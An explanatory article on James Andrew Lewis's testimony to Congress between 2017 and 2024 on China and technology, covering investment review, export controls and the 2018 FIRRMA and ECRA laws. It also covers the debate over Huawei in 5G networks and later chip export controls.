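# James Andrew Lewis's testimony to Congress on China and technology competition

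## Who is James Lewis, and when did he testify on China and technology?

James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat and Commerce Department official, is an American specialist in technology and national security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. Between 2017 and 2024 he testified at least eight times on China and technology, seven times before congressional committees and once before a commission that advises Congress. He discussed how China acquires foreign technology, the risks of depending on Chinese suppliers, and what the US government should do about both. American policy changed considerably over those years. In 2018 Congress expanded the government's power to review foreign investment and gave export controls a permanent legal basis, and it later addressed Chinese equipment in telephone networks and public funding for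 American chip-making.

### Career

Lewis used to work in the part of government that decides what American companies may sell abroad. He was a Foreign Service officer at the State Department and a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career civil servants, at the Commerce Department. At Commerce he handled policy on satellites, high-performance computers, semiconductors and encryption, which are all "dual-use" products, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. He also worked on high-technology trade with China and led the department's dealings with the House select committee that investigated Chinese acquisition of American technology in the late 1990s.

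According to his CSIS profile, *James Andrew Lewis*, he also helped create the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. He led the US delegation to the experts group on advanced civil and military technologies. Members agree on common lists of sensitive goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's sale. China is not a member. The arrangement replaced CoCom, a stricter Cold War body through which Western governments could block one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. Lewis opposes a new CoCom, which some critics of China want. In *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in early 2024, he called such regimes "antiques" and judged world technology markets too interconnected for one.

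He ran the technology program at CSIS for many years and rose to senior vice president, the title he held when he gave the Senate his testimony on *Communications Networks Safety and Security* (2024). He is now a non-resident senior adviser in its Economic Security and Technology Department, and he was still publishing there in 2026, mostly on cyber defence. For years he has also led an unofficial dialogue with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research body in Beijing. The dialogue is relevant to his testimony because he often supports a point with something a Chinese official or officer told him in private. Such remarks add detail that published documents lack, but they are nearly impossible for anyone else to check.

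### Witnesses, commissions and the two main legal tools

A committee invites an expert witness, who submits a written statement, summarises it aloud in a few minutes and answers members' questions. Members may send further written questions afterwards, known as questions for the record. Witnesses do not vote, and an invitation does not mean that the committee agrees with them. Lewis spoke for himself and not for his employer, CSIS, which takes no policy positions, as he noted in *Safeguarding the Federal Software Supply Chain* (Lewis, 2023).

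Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Review Commission) in October 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. Its twelve commissioners hold hearings, publish an annual report and recommend laws or executive action, but they cannot legislate.

Most of the legal argument in Lewis's testimony concerns two instruments. One is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. In 2017 it had nine Cabinet members, two ex officio members and any others the President appointed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2017). The buyer and seller usually notify the committee of a deal. It can then clear the deal, attach conditions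 or advise the President to block it. CFIUS has legal authority to review only "covered transactions", which in 2017 broadly meant deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business.

Export controls apply to the technology itself, whoever owns the company. They require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or people, and officials weigh the item, the destination, the recipient and the likely use. CFIUS reviews a Chinese firm's purchase of a California chip designer, but the designer may need an export licence to send its blueprints to Shanghai. Lewis (2017), in *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment CFIUS*, listed federal research spending with CFIUS review and export controls as a third protection for the American technology base.

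### The appearances

| Date | Body | Subject and main request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2017 | Review Commission | China's information controls and cyber strategy: insist on reciprocal treatment of American and Chinese companies |
| 14 September 2017 | Senate Banking Committee | CFIUS: widen the range of deals it can review, and invest more in research |
| 14 May 2019 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5G mobile networks: keep Chinese suppliers out |
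| 4 March 2020 | Senate Commerce Committee | 5G supply chains: reduce reliance on Chinese equipment |
| 15 July 2021 | Senate Commerce Committee | Supply chains: put federal money into American technology and industry |
| 29 November 2023 | House Oversight subcommittee | Security of the federal government's software supply chain |
| 15 February 2024 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Communications networks: make the origin of digital products easier to trace, and restrict the riskiest Chinese technology |
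| 11 December 2024 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Chinese hacking of telephone companies: penalise Chinese espionage, and confirm the Federal Communications Commission as the regulator in charge |

The February 2024 date comes from *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries* (2024), which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute, published for a fellow witness. Lewis also testified to the Review Commission on 30 January 2014, at a hearing on China's military modernisation.

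The most important feature of the list is the gap in 2018. That August the President signed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which widened the authority of CFIUS, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Lewis is not known to have testified on these subjects that year, and several hearings where he might have been expected had other witnesses. William Carter represented CSIS at a January hearing on China's emerging technologies, held by a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee (2018). In July Lewis's colleague William Reinsch testified to a House Foreign Affairs Committee panel on Chinese investment. The House Oversight Committee's *Countering China* (2018), a September hearing on technology and innovation, had four witnesses, none of them from CSIS. Lewis's main testimony on CFIUS came eleven months before the two laws were signed. He is also not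 known to have appeared before the Review Commission after May 2017.

Lewis also continued to write about China and technology outside his testimony to Congress. In January 2018 the think tank CSIS published *Meeting the China Challenge*, a volume he edited and partly wrote. It discusses how to respond to China's "managed economy", his term for a system of state plans, subsidies and market barriers that favours Chinese firms.

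### The May 2017 testimony to the Review Commission

The hearing on 4 May 2017 dealt mainly with censorship, propaganda and cyber warfare. Lewis shared the last panel with Chris Demchak, a professor at the US Naval War College. Technology acquisition was one of several topics, but Lewis's statement contains much of the description of China that he gave the Senate four months later.

In *China's Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy*, Lewis (2017) began by saying that China had been lucky. Wars in the Middle East and political turmoil at home had weakened the United States. Russia, a possible rival, was in decline and had chosen to partner with Beijing, and no other country posed a serious challenge. China's weakness was internal. When Xi Jinping took power, the trends were running against continued Communist Party rule. Lewis saw the anti-corruption campaign,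 the centralisation of intelligence and the reform of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as also strengthening Xi's own authority.

China's cyber policy stemmed from the same worry. Lewis said it had four goals, which were to protect political stability and Party rule, promote Chinese content and technology, reshape international rules in China's favour, and resist what Beijing saw as American hegemony. The doctrine connecting them is "cyber sovereignty", the claim that each state may govern the internet on its own territory as it sees fit. He thought the policy had worked at home, because networks run on physical equipment and a government can control equipment inside its borders if it accepts the drawbacks. In China's case, these included cutting researchers and businesses off from useful foreign services. He was much less impressed by the policy's results abroad. He described the partnership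 with Russia on internet rules as "a marriage of convenience, not love", and thought the two countries' joint diplomacy had achieved little beyond alarming gullible Western observers.

China's industrial policy came from this desire for control as well as from commercial ambition. Its leaders distrusted Western technology and wanted "national champions", companies that the state supports until they can dominate world markets. In his oral statement, part of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy* (2017), Lewis told the commissioners that China was on its third or fourth attempt to build a semiconductor industry and that the earlier ones had failed. This time it was using a new method, buying Western companies, which solved many of its problems with skills and know-how. He saw a comparable threat in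 artificial intelligence, robotics and cloud services. If he was right about the method, better defences against hacking would not be enough, since China could acquire the technology through ordinary purchases.

None of the commissioners asked Lewis about Chinese purchases of technology companies. Larry Wortzel, who co-chaired the hearing, asked how the United States and its allies could counter Chinese plans for wartime cyberattacks. Lewis answered that China's great weakness was its lack of allies, and he recommended closer ties with Japan and Australia. Katherine Tobin asked about Chinese interest in THAAD, an American missile-defence system then newly deployed in South Korea. Lewis called it a logical target, since Chinese spies had spent five years trying to get into every weapon system the United States might use against China.

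The commissioners pressed Lewis most on the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi renounced the hacking of commercial secrets for the benefit of their companies. Jonathan Stivers, who had served in the Obama administration and had privately doubted that the deal would work, asked whether Chinese hacking had really declined. Lewis said that the security companies he had interviewed all agreed it had. He credited an American threat to announce sanctions on the morning of Xi's state visit, and Xi's wish to stop PLA units from hacking for private profit. Dennis Shea, the vice chairman, objected that the agreement required an end to commercial theft, not just a reduction, and that the hackers might only have become harder to detect. Lewis replied that the agreement was deliberately written to allow military espionage, so the theft of dual-use technology could continue without a breach, and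 that he had not seen Chinese hackers become more skilled. Carolyn Bartholomew, who chaired the Commission, said she had heard that incidents had been rising again since the January inauguration. Lewis talked about Russia and internet governance in response, but did not address the reported increase.

Shea and Bartholomew had reason to worry about this. Lewis had written in 2017 that espionage was "no longer the most salient topic", though he qualified this with "so far" and warned that the agreement could leave China with a more focused intelligence service. In February 2024 he told a House subcommittee that Chinese spying had exceeded anything seen in the Cold War, and that December he described Obama's 2015 intervention as short-lived. His 2017 view of China's military intentions held up less well. He did not think then that attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States were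 central to Chinese planning. In December 2024 he told senators that China had already placed malicious code on critical infrastructure networks, which he called a precursor to attack.

In 2017 Lewis wanted a policy "more assertive, but not confrontational", with sustained contact at senior levels. He said its catchphrase should be reciprocity, meaning that Chinese companies should expect the same treatment in America that American companies receive in China. But in September he advised the Senate Banking Committee against a reciprocity test in investment reviews because, he argued, markets already price such things in. He appears to have meant reciprocity as a demand to press in negotiations with Beijing, not as a rule for approving individual purchases.

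The hearing offers little evidence that Lewis influenced the Commission's position on CFIUS. Bartholomew noted in her opening remarks that the Commission's most recent annual report, which predated his statement, had already recommended reforms to strengthen CFIUS. When the Commission sent the hearing record to congressional leaders in July 2017, it promised to examine the same issues in greater depth in that year's annual report, due in November.

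### The submission to the Trade Representative

Lewis also wrote a statement in 2017 that is easy to mistake for congressional testimony. In August, the US Trade Representative, who conducts trade policy for the President, opened an investigation of China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Lewis submitted his statement in September. The version republished in 2020, *Section 301 Investigation*, is described as "testimony" in a note, but it went to the executive branch, not to Congress.

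Whole passages match his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that month. Both texts contrast Alibaba, which built a data centre in Seattle without having to become a junior partner in a joint venture or hand over source code, with American companies that face such demands in China. Because the texts repeat the same argument, they should not count as two separate pieces of evidence of his influence.

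Lewis argued in the submission that foreign direct investment, not theft, was the largest channel through which technology had reached China. Western aircraft makers set up joint production there as a condition of entering the market, and over two decades they taught Chinese workers about machining tolerances, weld quality and careful assembly. He doubted that Washington could have prevented this, because aircraft makers in other countries would have invested anyway. He recommended that the United States join Europe and Japan in pressing China for reciprocal treatment, and that it invest more in science. "This should not be a trade war," he wrote. In 2018 the Trump administration used the investigation's findings to justify tariffs on Chinese goods.

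## Should investment review or export controls limit China's access to technology?

Lewis thought the United States needed both investment review and export controls, and that Congress should be careful about which tasks it assigned to each. He testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 14 September 2017, the day after President Trump stopped a Chinese investment fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company. It was the committee's first hearing on CFIUS in a decade. Lewis appeared with Clay Lowery, who had overseen CFIUS reviews at the Treasury, and Kevin Wolf, who had taken part in them and had run export controls at the Commerce Department until that January.

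### How China acquires technology

In his written statement, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), Lewis said that intellectual property theft was no longer the most important problem. He said theft peaked between 2000 and 2015, and blamed it more on lax American defences than on Chinese skill. He said China now extracted technology from Western companies in exchange for access to its market, and used subsidies and a protected home market to build up national champions. It had also turned to buying foreign firms for their know-how, as he had told the Review Commission in May.

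His example was aircraft coproduction, which he also described to the Trade Representative. China's Soviet-supplied factories used to make shoddy planes. Coproduction greatly improved them, mostly without theft, and by 2017 China had announced its own airliner. Lewis expected Beijing to be tempted to support the airliner with subsidies, pressure on Chinese airlines to buy it, and barriers against foreign competitors. Better network security and CFIUS would not have prevented the transfer of technology, because it took place under contract in Chinese factories.

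Lewis also thought most estimates of the cost of Chinese espionage were exaggerated. He argued that a country could steal $600 billion worth of intellectual property but gain much less if it could not turn the material into products. This is a fair point about China's gain, but it leaves out the victims' losses, and he offered no estimate of his own. He also conceded that China now had the money and skill to use much of what it took, which would make each theft more damaging than before. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report published under Michael McCaul, who became chairman in 2023, still put the theft at upwards of $600 billion a year.

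Lewis (2019) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May that illicit acquisition of technology "remains central to Chinese espionage". He warned that China might expand an already massive campaign if tighter political control damaged its own innovative companies. This is compatible with his 2017 testimony, since technology can be the main target of Chinese spies even if China gets more of it through joint ventures and purchases. But his emphasis had changed. Senators who heard only the 2017 testimony could reasonably have concluded that espionage was a shrinking problem.

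### Deals and technology

Some reformers wanted CFIUS to review joint ventures overseas and stakes too small to give a foreign investor control. Lewis thought export controls could handle both better. He also saw no need for CFIUS to draw up a list of critical technologies, since the Commerce, Defense and State Departments already kept lists, though some needed updating. The main kind of deal he wanted CFIUS to start reviewing was the "greenfield" investment, in which a foreign company opens a new facility or subsidiary instead of buying an existing business.

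Suppose a Chinese fund buys 8 per cent of a California start-up that designs chips for drones. The fund cannot run the company, but it may send an observer to board meetings and look at the designs. In 2017 CFIUS could not have reviewed this deal, because the fund gained no control. Export rules might have applied, since showing controlled designs to a foreign person counts as a transfer even inside the United States. But the start-up would have needed a licence only if the designs, the recipient or the intended use fell under an existing control. If the chip was a new kind that no official had yet described, the start-up could probably have shown the designs without a licence. Lewis recognised this weakness when he told Senator Tim Scott that "our regulations are post facto," meaning they miss technology that does not exist yet.

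Under the 2018 laws, CFIUS can review the stake if the start-up works with critical technology. It could let the fund keep its shares on condition that the fund never sees the designs, or advise the President to block the deal. Export controls would still apply afterwards, for instance if an employee emailed controlled designs to an engineer in Shenzhen. Both protections depend partly on officials identifying emerging and foundational technologies, as ECRA requires. Those technologies count as "critical technology" in CFIUS reviews. If officials have neither listed nor identified the new chip, it may fall outside both systems.

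Lewis was less consistent about such cases at the hearing than in his written statement. When the chairman, Mike Crapo, asked for an example of a gap in CFIUS's authority, Lewis cited a Defense Department report on greenfield investments in Silicon Valley. He appears to have meant a study by the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's technology outreach office. Michael Brown, who led that research, said it covered Chinese investment in early-stage companies. Many such investments are the small stakes that Lewis, in his written statement, left to export controls.

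### The other witnesses

Wolf put more weight on export controls than Lewis did. He said officials could make them as broad or narrow as security required and aim them at particular countries without discouraging investment from others. He advised Congress to change the CFIUS statute only where new regulations, another body of law or more staff could not solve the problem. He saw gaps, including foreign property deals near military sites and limits on sharing information with allies. He also warned that export controls imposed by one country alone usually encourage companies to do the work abroad, although they can be useful briefly against a new threat.

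Mario Mancuso, a former Commerce under secretary, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2018 that American strategy should centre on export controls, not CFIUS. But he said export control practice still reflected a time when the worry was products leaving the country, whereas foreigners were now acquiring some emerging technologies inside the United States. He doubted that the agencies had the resources or experience to deal with this (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Modernizing Export Controls*, 2018).

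Lowery wanted CFIUS to keep to foreign purchases of American businesses, and opposed adding greenfield investments. Unlike Lewis, he was open to compulsory filing for state-owned buyers. When he testified again in April 2018, Congress was considering a FIRRMA bill that, as introduced, also covered some transfers of technology abroad. Lowery supported reform in general, but he predicted in the House Financial Services Committee's *H.R. 4311, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2018) that the caseload would rise from about 200 transactions a year to several thousand. He said CFIUS had roughly 100 people, none of them specialists in the technologies, while about 500 worked on export controls. He also objected that an American company would need review to send technology abroad through a joint venture, but not to send the same technology under an ordinary contract.

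Brown, a former chief executive of the security company Symantec, argued for a broader CFIUS at the same hearing. He found that Chinese investors took part in 16 per cent of American venture-capital deals in 2015 and 11 per cent in the first ten months of 2017, up from between 1 and 6 per cent in 2010–14. Since investors examine many more companies than they fund, he estimated that Chinese investors had together seen more than half of recent deals.

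Brown gave five reasons why export controls could not replace CFIUS reform:

- They had typically covered products, not emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence.
- They therefore tended to look backward.
- Agreement with allies through the Wassenaar Arrangement usually took two to three years.
- They did not deter transfers that China forced through joint ventures.
- Compliance was in practice voluntary, and a small start-up might not know that it needed a licence.

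The first two reasons concern how officials had used export controls rather than what the law allowed, so Wolf could reply that the government already had the power to act faster. The point about start-ups is harder to answer, because a licence requirement does little if the company has never heard of it. A CFIUS review lets officials examine the investor before it gets the designs.

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought both sides were focusing on the wrong channels. In *Chinese Technology Acquisition Is Not About Investing In the US*, Scissors (2018) argued that investment in the United States had always been a minor one. According to his institute's database, technology made up only 5 per cent of China's worldwide investment between 2005 and 2017. Chinese investment in American technology passed $10 billion in 2016, but $6 billion of that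 was spent on one distributor of computer products. He believed that China got most of its technology through theft and through business outside the United States, especially in China itself. He therefore thought a stricter CFIUS would push more of this acquisition abroad, but he still wanted Congress to pass the reform quickly.

Scissors's database counts only deals of $100 million or more, so it misses most of the start-up investments that worried Brown. Scissors accepted that small acquisitions were a legitimate concern. His view of joint ventures was close to Lewis's, and his argument fits the aircraft example well. They disagreed about theft. Scissors thought it had remained heavy and wanted severe sanctions on Chinese companies that benefited from it.

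### Questions from the senators

Several senators asked how well CFIUS could track Chinese investment. David Perdue noted that estimates of Chinese investment in the United States in 2016 ranged from about $10 billion to $56 billion. Lewis replied that money often passed through small Caribbean islands, which made it hard to tell whether the Chinese state was behind a purchase. Chris Van Hollen asked whether the government could spot a series of purchases that looked harmless one by one. Lewis said it could not yet do so adequately, and suggested more resources for the National Intelligence Council, which analyses long-term trends for the intelligence agencies. Wolf and Lowery said CFIUS already looked for such patterns.

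John Kennedy asked whether CFIUS should be used "as a sword" to obtain equal treatment for American companies in China. Lowery said no, because this would punish American firms that needed investment. Lewis disagreed "a little bit", saying that a negotiator should not give up any tool in advance. He had already told Crapo that CFIUS should look for reciprocity in investments, but his written testimony rejected a reciprocity test. These positions are consistent only if he meant to threaten restrictions during trade talks, and he never explained how CFIUS could make such threats while judging each deal on security alone.

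Lewis told Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat, that Chinese purchases of hotels and cinemas posed no risk. Seven months later, Representative Brad Sherman argued that Chinese ownership of the AMC cinema chain could keep films that Beijing disliked off American screens.

In answer to Brown's written questions, Lewis said CFIUS should consider whether a purchase would give a foreign government access to Americans' data. He thought it could do so without new legislation, though mentioning data in a bill would send a clear signal. He saw little danger of an adversary using food as a weapon, but suggested consulting the Agriculture Department about purchases of advanced genetic research. He also recommended better tracking of mergers and more money for the intelligence group that supports CFIUS, and disclosed that he occasionally advised it.

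Robert Menendez asked about Citgo, an American oil refiner owned by Venezuela's state oil company, which had pledged 49.9 per cent of its shares to Russia's Rosneft. Wolf and Lowery said they did not know enough to judge the case. Lewis said that CFIUS should review the acquisition and that a proposal from Senator John Cornyn would make CFIUS's authority clearer. Lewis was also less worried than Wolf about conflicts of interest, which Menendez had asked about too, because CFIUS members speak for their agencies and not for themselves.

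Later use of the testimony is hard to find. Scissors does not cite it. Robert Pittenger, FIRRMA's author in the House, credited Cornyn's office, the Treasury and industry when he described work on the bill in April 2018.

### What Congress enacted

The table compares Lewis's recommendations with the laws signed in August 2018, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform* (2018). "Adopted" means the law matched his advice, not that he caused it.

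| Issue | Lewis in 2017 | Law as enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-controlling stakes | Leave them to export controls | CFIUS may review stakes in businesses involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data | Rejected |
| Overseas joint ventures | Leave them to export controls | No separate new CFIUS power over them | Adopted |
| Technology lists | Update the export control lists, with no extra list for CFIUS | Agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies, Commerce controls them, and CFIUS uses the results | Adopted |
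| Mandatory filing | Keep filing voluntary | Compulsory in certain cases | Rejected |
| New investments built from scratch | Let CFIUS intervene when security requires it | New power over property deals near sensitive government sites, but not over new businesses in general | Partly adopted |
| State-owned buyers | Consider more explicit policies | Compulsory filing and closer scrutiny where a foreign government has a substantial interest | Adopted |
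| Sharing information with allies | Create a more formal system | Recommends that CFIUS establish a process | Partly adopted |
| Resources | Provide more | Authorises $20 million a year, plus filing fees of up to 1 per cent of a deal's value, capped at $300,000 | Adopted |
| "Net benefit" or reciprocity test | Do not add one | None added; national security remains the standard | Adopted |

The joint venture provision was still in dispute that summer. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)*, written while the House and Senate had separate bills, listed joint ventures among the deals that the House bill would cover but the Senate bill would not.

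Congress's most important departure from Lewis's advice was its refusal to leave non-controlling stakes to export controls. This gave CFIUS a chance to stop the hypothetical drone-chip deal, which his written plan would have left to a licensing system that he admitted was out of date. In two smaller provisions closer to his views, Congress suggested that CFIUS consider patterns of recent transactions and whether a deal would expose Americans' personal data to a foreign government.

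ECRA replaced a 1979 statute that had expired in 2001. Since then, the government had used emergency powers to control exports of dual-use goods. Wolf had praised the House bill's method for finding new technologies to control. Agencies would consult experts in government, industry and universities, publish draft controls for comment, and then take them to the multilateral control bodies. In an emergency, they could impose the controls at once. Success depended on whether the Commerce Department would do this work.

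### How Commerce carried out ECRA

In July 2021, Lewis (2021) told the Senate Commerce Committee in *Implementing Supply Chain Resiliency* that ECRA had suffered "implementation problems". He said that Commerce had long seen itself as an agency for promoting exports, and that this still shaped its culture. He also said that its controls rested largely on a Cold War view of technology, preserved in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which he had helped to create.

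McCaul's House Foreign Affairs Committee report supports much of the complaint. ECRA's requirement to identify emerging and foundational technologies had produced no controls on foundational ones. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Nazak Nikakhtar, who had been acting head of Commerce's export control bureau, both described a conflict between protecting security and promoting exports. In 2017, the committee that settles licensing disputes between agencies handled 112 cases, and its Commerce chair decided against the majority in 18 of them. These figures don't show that Commerce's commercial culture was the reason.

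Some of the delay may also have come from a shortage of people and the difficulty of the work. Wolf had told senators in 2017 that the previous overhaul of military and space controls took seven years and the spare time of hundreds of experts. Describing technologies that were still emerging would be harder.

Chip controls since then have made Lewis's description look dated. In 2022 Commerce restricted China's access to certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia, the American chip designer, responded by cutting the speed of the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second in its models for China, which kept them outside the rules. Commerce closed that gap in 2023 by considering a chip's total processing performance, and in 2024 it added controls on advanced memory.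 An agency interested only in promoting exports would be unlikely to have imposed these controls, although McCaul's report mostly credits the White House for the tougher approach. Commerce also took a long time to tighten some controls, and until December 2024 it kept AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, on a list of trusted companies that could obtain certain goods without individual licences.

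Since 2025 the government has loosened some controls and tightened others, often for reasons that Lewis's complaint does not cover. In July 2025 Commerce dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that Commerce loosened controls again in July 2026, clearing the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. The decisions on China seem to reflect the President's bargaining more than the habits of Commerce officials.

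In November 2026 Commerce tightened the rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in China and certain other countries. A Chinese company can train an AI model on a computer in Malaysia without any chip entering China, and controls written around shipments of goods would not cover this. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting rules are exempt from this licence requirement.

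The United States does not appear to have left Wassenaar, but it has largely bypassed the arrangement on chips. It imposed controls under its own laws and negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands, two important makers of chip equipment, to align their rules with its own. This avoids the long wait for agreement that Brown described, but it leaves differences between countries' controls. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, were still urging Washington in July 2026 to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

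## Why did he want Chinese suppliers kept out of 5G and other networks?

From 2019 Lewis testified mostly about technology coming from China, whereas investment review and export controls deal with technology going there. He wanted to keep Chinese suppliers out of telephone networks because a carrier has to trust the maker of its equipment for as long as the equipment is in use, and he did not think a Chinese manufacturer could refuse an order from its government. His main concern was Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of network equipment, followed by its smaller rival ZTE. Many countries were then choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which can connect cars, factories and medical devices as well as phones.

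### Why inspection could not settle the question

Lewis (2019), in *5G The Impact on National Security Intellectual Property and Competition*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that major network equipment has a dedicated channel to its manufacturer. The equipment uses this channel to report its condition and receive software updates, usually without the carrier's knowledge. A carrier could install a Huawei switch in perfect condition, and a month later Huawei could send an update that created a security flaw or cut off service. An engineer who took the switch apart on delivery would not have found the problem, because the later update introduced it.

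Britain set up a centre to review the patches Huawei sent to British networks, but according to Lewis it concluded that it could not be sure of detecting a hostile command.

Lewis's last argument was about Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to help the intelligence services on request, and Lewis said they could not appeal. He thought the law only formalized existing practice. Even a completely trustworthy Chinese company could later receive such an order, so a buyer had to decide whether it trusted the Chinese government. Robert Strayer, a State Department official on the hearing's first panel, agreed that suppliers "could be ordered to undermine network security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lindsey Graham*.

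After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked how to judge the threat from different kinds of equipment. In *Questions for the Record*, Lewis (2019) invited him to imagine that the builder of his house had decided to burgle it. The builder would know the layout, might have kept a key and might have added a hidden way in.

Huawei has always denied spying for Beijing. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in early 2019 that he would refuse a request to do so, and on the day of the Senate hearing its chairman, Liang Hua, offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's. But if Lewis was right about Chinese law, Huawei could make these promises sincerely and still be unable to keep them.

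His evidence was stronger on what Huawei could do than on what it had done. His main example was the African Union's headquarters, which China built with Chinese technology. Administrators noticed that large amounts of data left the empty building at about two every morning, and traced it to Shanghai. China denied spying on the building. Even if the account is right, it concerns an office computer network and does not show that Huawei misused an update to a telephone network. In February 2024, Lewis told a House subcommittee that China's position as a supplier had so far led to rampant espionage but no disruption.

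### The British compromise

A mobile phone connects by radio to a nearby mast. The masts and their base stations form the radio access network, often called the edge. This network passes traffic to the core, where specialised routers and switches direct billions of calls and data connections. Britain planned to let Huawei supply the radio access network but not the core, and to keep its equipment away from sensitive places such as the government offices around Whitehall. Lewis described the plan as recently announced, although in May 2019 the public knew of it only from a leak. The government formally adopted it in January 2020 and limited Huawei to 35 per cent of the access network.

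Lewis doubted that separating the core from the rest of the network would work. Both parts connect back to the manufacturer, which can monitor traffic and change software in either. The core is more useful to a spy because it carries traffic in bulk, but 5G base stations have enough computing power to do some of the work the core used to do. Carriers in Britain and Germany would also be building 5G on top of 4G networks that already contained Huawei equipment.

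Supporters of a partial ban accepted that Huawei was a risk but thought they could reduce it to an acceptable level. Careful network design could limit the equipment's access to data, and the 35 per cent limit meant that a hostile command could not shut down every mast. Britain also wanted to avoid depending on only two other suppliers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *5G Supply Chain Security* (2023), the record of a hearing on 4 March 2020, Lewis said that some American technology companies thought the plan could work. Senator Ron Johnson said that Huawei would sell its equipment somewhere, and that American communications would have to cross networks that used it whatever Washington banned.

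Michael Murphy, Nokia's chief technology officer for the Americas, testified at the same hearing that isolating equipment by type or location did not work, because a breach in one part of a network could spread. Nokia stood to gain from a ban on Huawei, but American and Australian agencies had reached the same conclusion.

Lewis became more open to a partial ban. In 2019 he told Senator Charles Grassley that data from countries with Chinese equipment suggested the espionage risk was real and "cannot be mitigated effectively". He did not identify the data. In March 2020 Senator Mike Lee asked whether the distinction between core and edge mattered for security. Lewis said that countries wanting no risk should avoid Huawei, but that those using it could manage the risk if they worked hard. "I think it can be done," he said. He also told Lee that the technical debate was unresolved, so his shift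 probably did not come from new evidence. When the chairman, Roger Wicker, suggested that he sounded relaxed about Britain's decision, Lewis said he would have preferred a full ban like Australia's, but "you have to play the hand you're dealt".

Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked in writing how great a threat Huawei and ZTE posed outside the core of American networks. Lewis replied that computing at the edge still left opportunities for espionage and disruption. He thought the older Huawei equipment in small American networks was less risky. But the owners had not designed those networks for security, and China might use them to reach larger ones.

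Britain reversed its decision in July 2020. It banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered carriers to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. Lewis had told Wicker that the British might change their minds, but the immediate cause was an export control the United States imposed in May 2020, which restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's cyber security agency decided that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. The export control seems to have influenced British policy more than the argument about core and edge did.

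### The economic evidence

Lewis also argued that Chinese subsidies were driving Western suppliers out of the market. In 2019 he listed five major makers of telecoms network equipment in order of market share: Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung. Wicker, however, said the next year that Huawei was the largest. None of the five was American, and the last American producer, Lucent, had disappeared more than a decade earlier.

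Much of his evidence on prices came from sources that nobody else could check:

| Claim | Lewis's source |
|---|---|
| Huawei routinely charged 20 to 30 per cent less than competitors | An unpublished study by a European government |
| Huawei offered 90 per cent off the market price in one competition | An unnamed European telecoms executive |
| Indian carriers received large discounts, sometimes as free or cheap loans | None given |
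| China would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or more, to enter a market it wanted for intelligence reasons | Unnamed law enforcement and intelligence agencies |
| Only 30 per cent of Huawei's equipment used Chinese technology | An unnamed Huawei executive |

Johnson tried to get a firmer figure in 2020 by asking the Nokia and Ericsson witnesses how large a cost disadvantage they faced, but neither gave a number. Murphy, who had set up a research laboratory in China 25 years earlier, said Huawei and ZTE grew quickly because provinces bought their equipment and universities did research for them cheaply or free. He added in his written statement that Chinese suppliers offered payment terms that competitors could not get from commercial banks. This supports Lewis's claim that Huawei had state help, but not his percentages.

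Lewis's claim that the industry depended on American components was better supported. He told the Judiciary Committee that none of the five companies could build 5G equipment without products from Intel, Qualcomm, Xilinx and Cisco. Ericsson later told Senator Amy Klobuchar that American suppliers provided up to 90 per cent of the active components in its 5G base stations. This dependence gave Washington the leverage it used against Huawei in May 2020.

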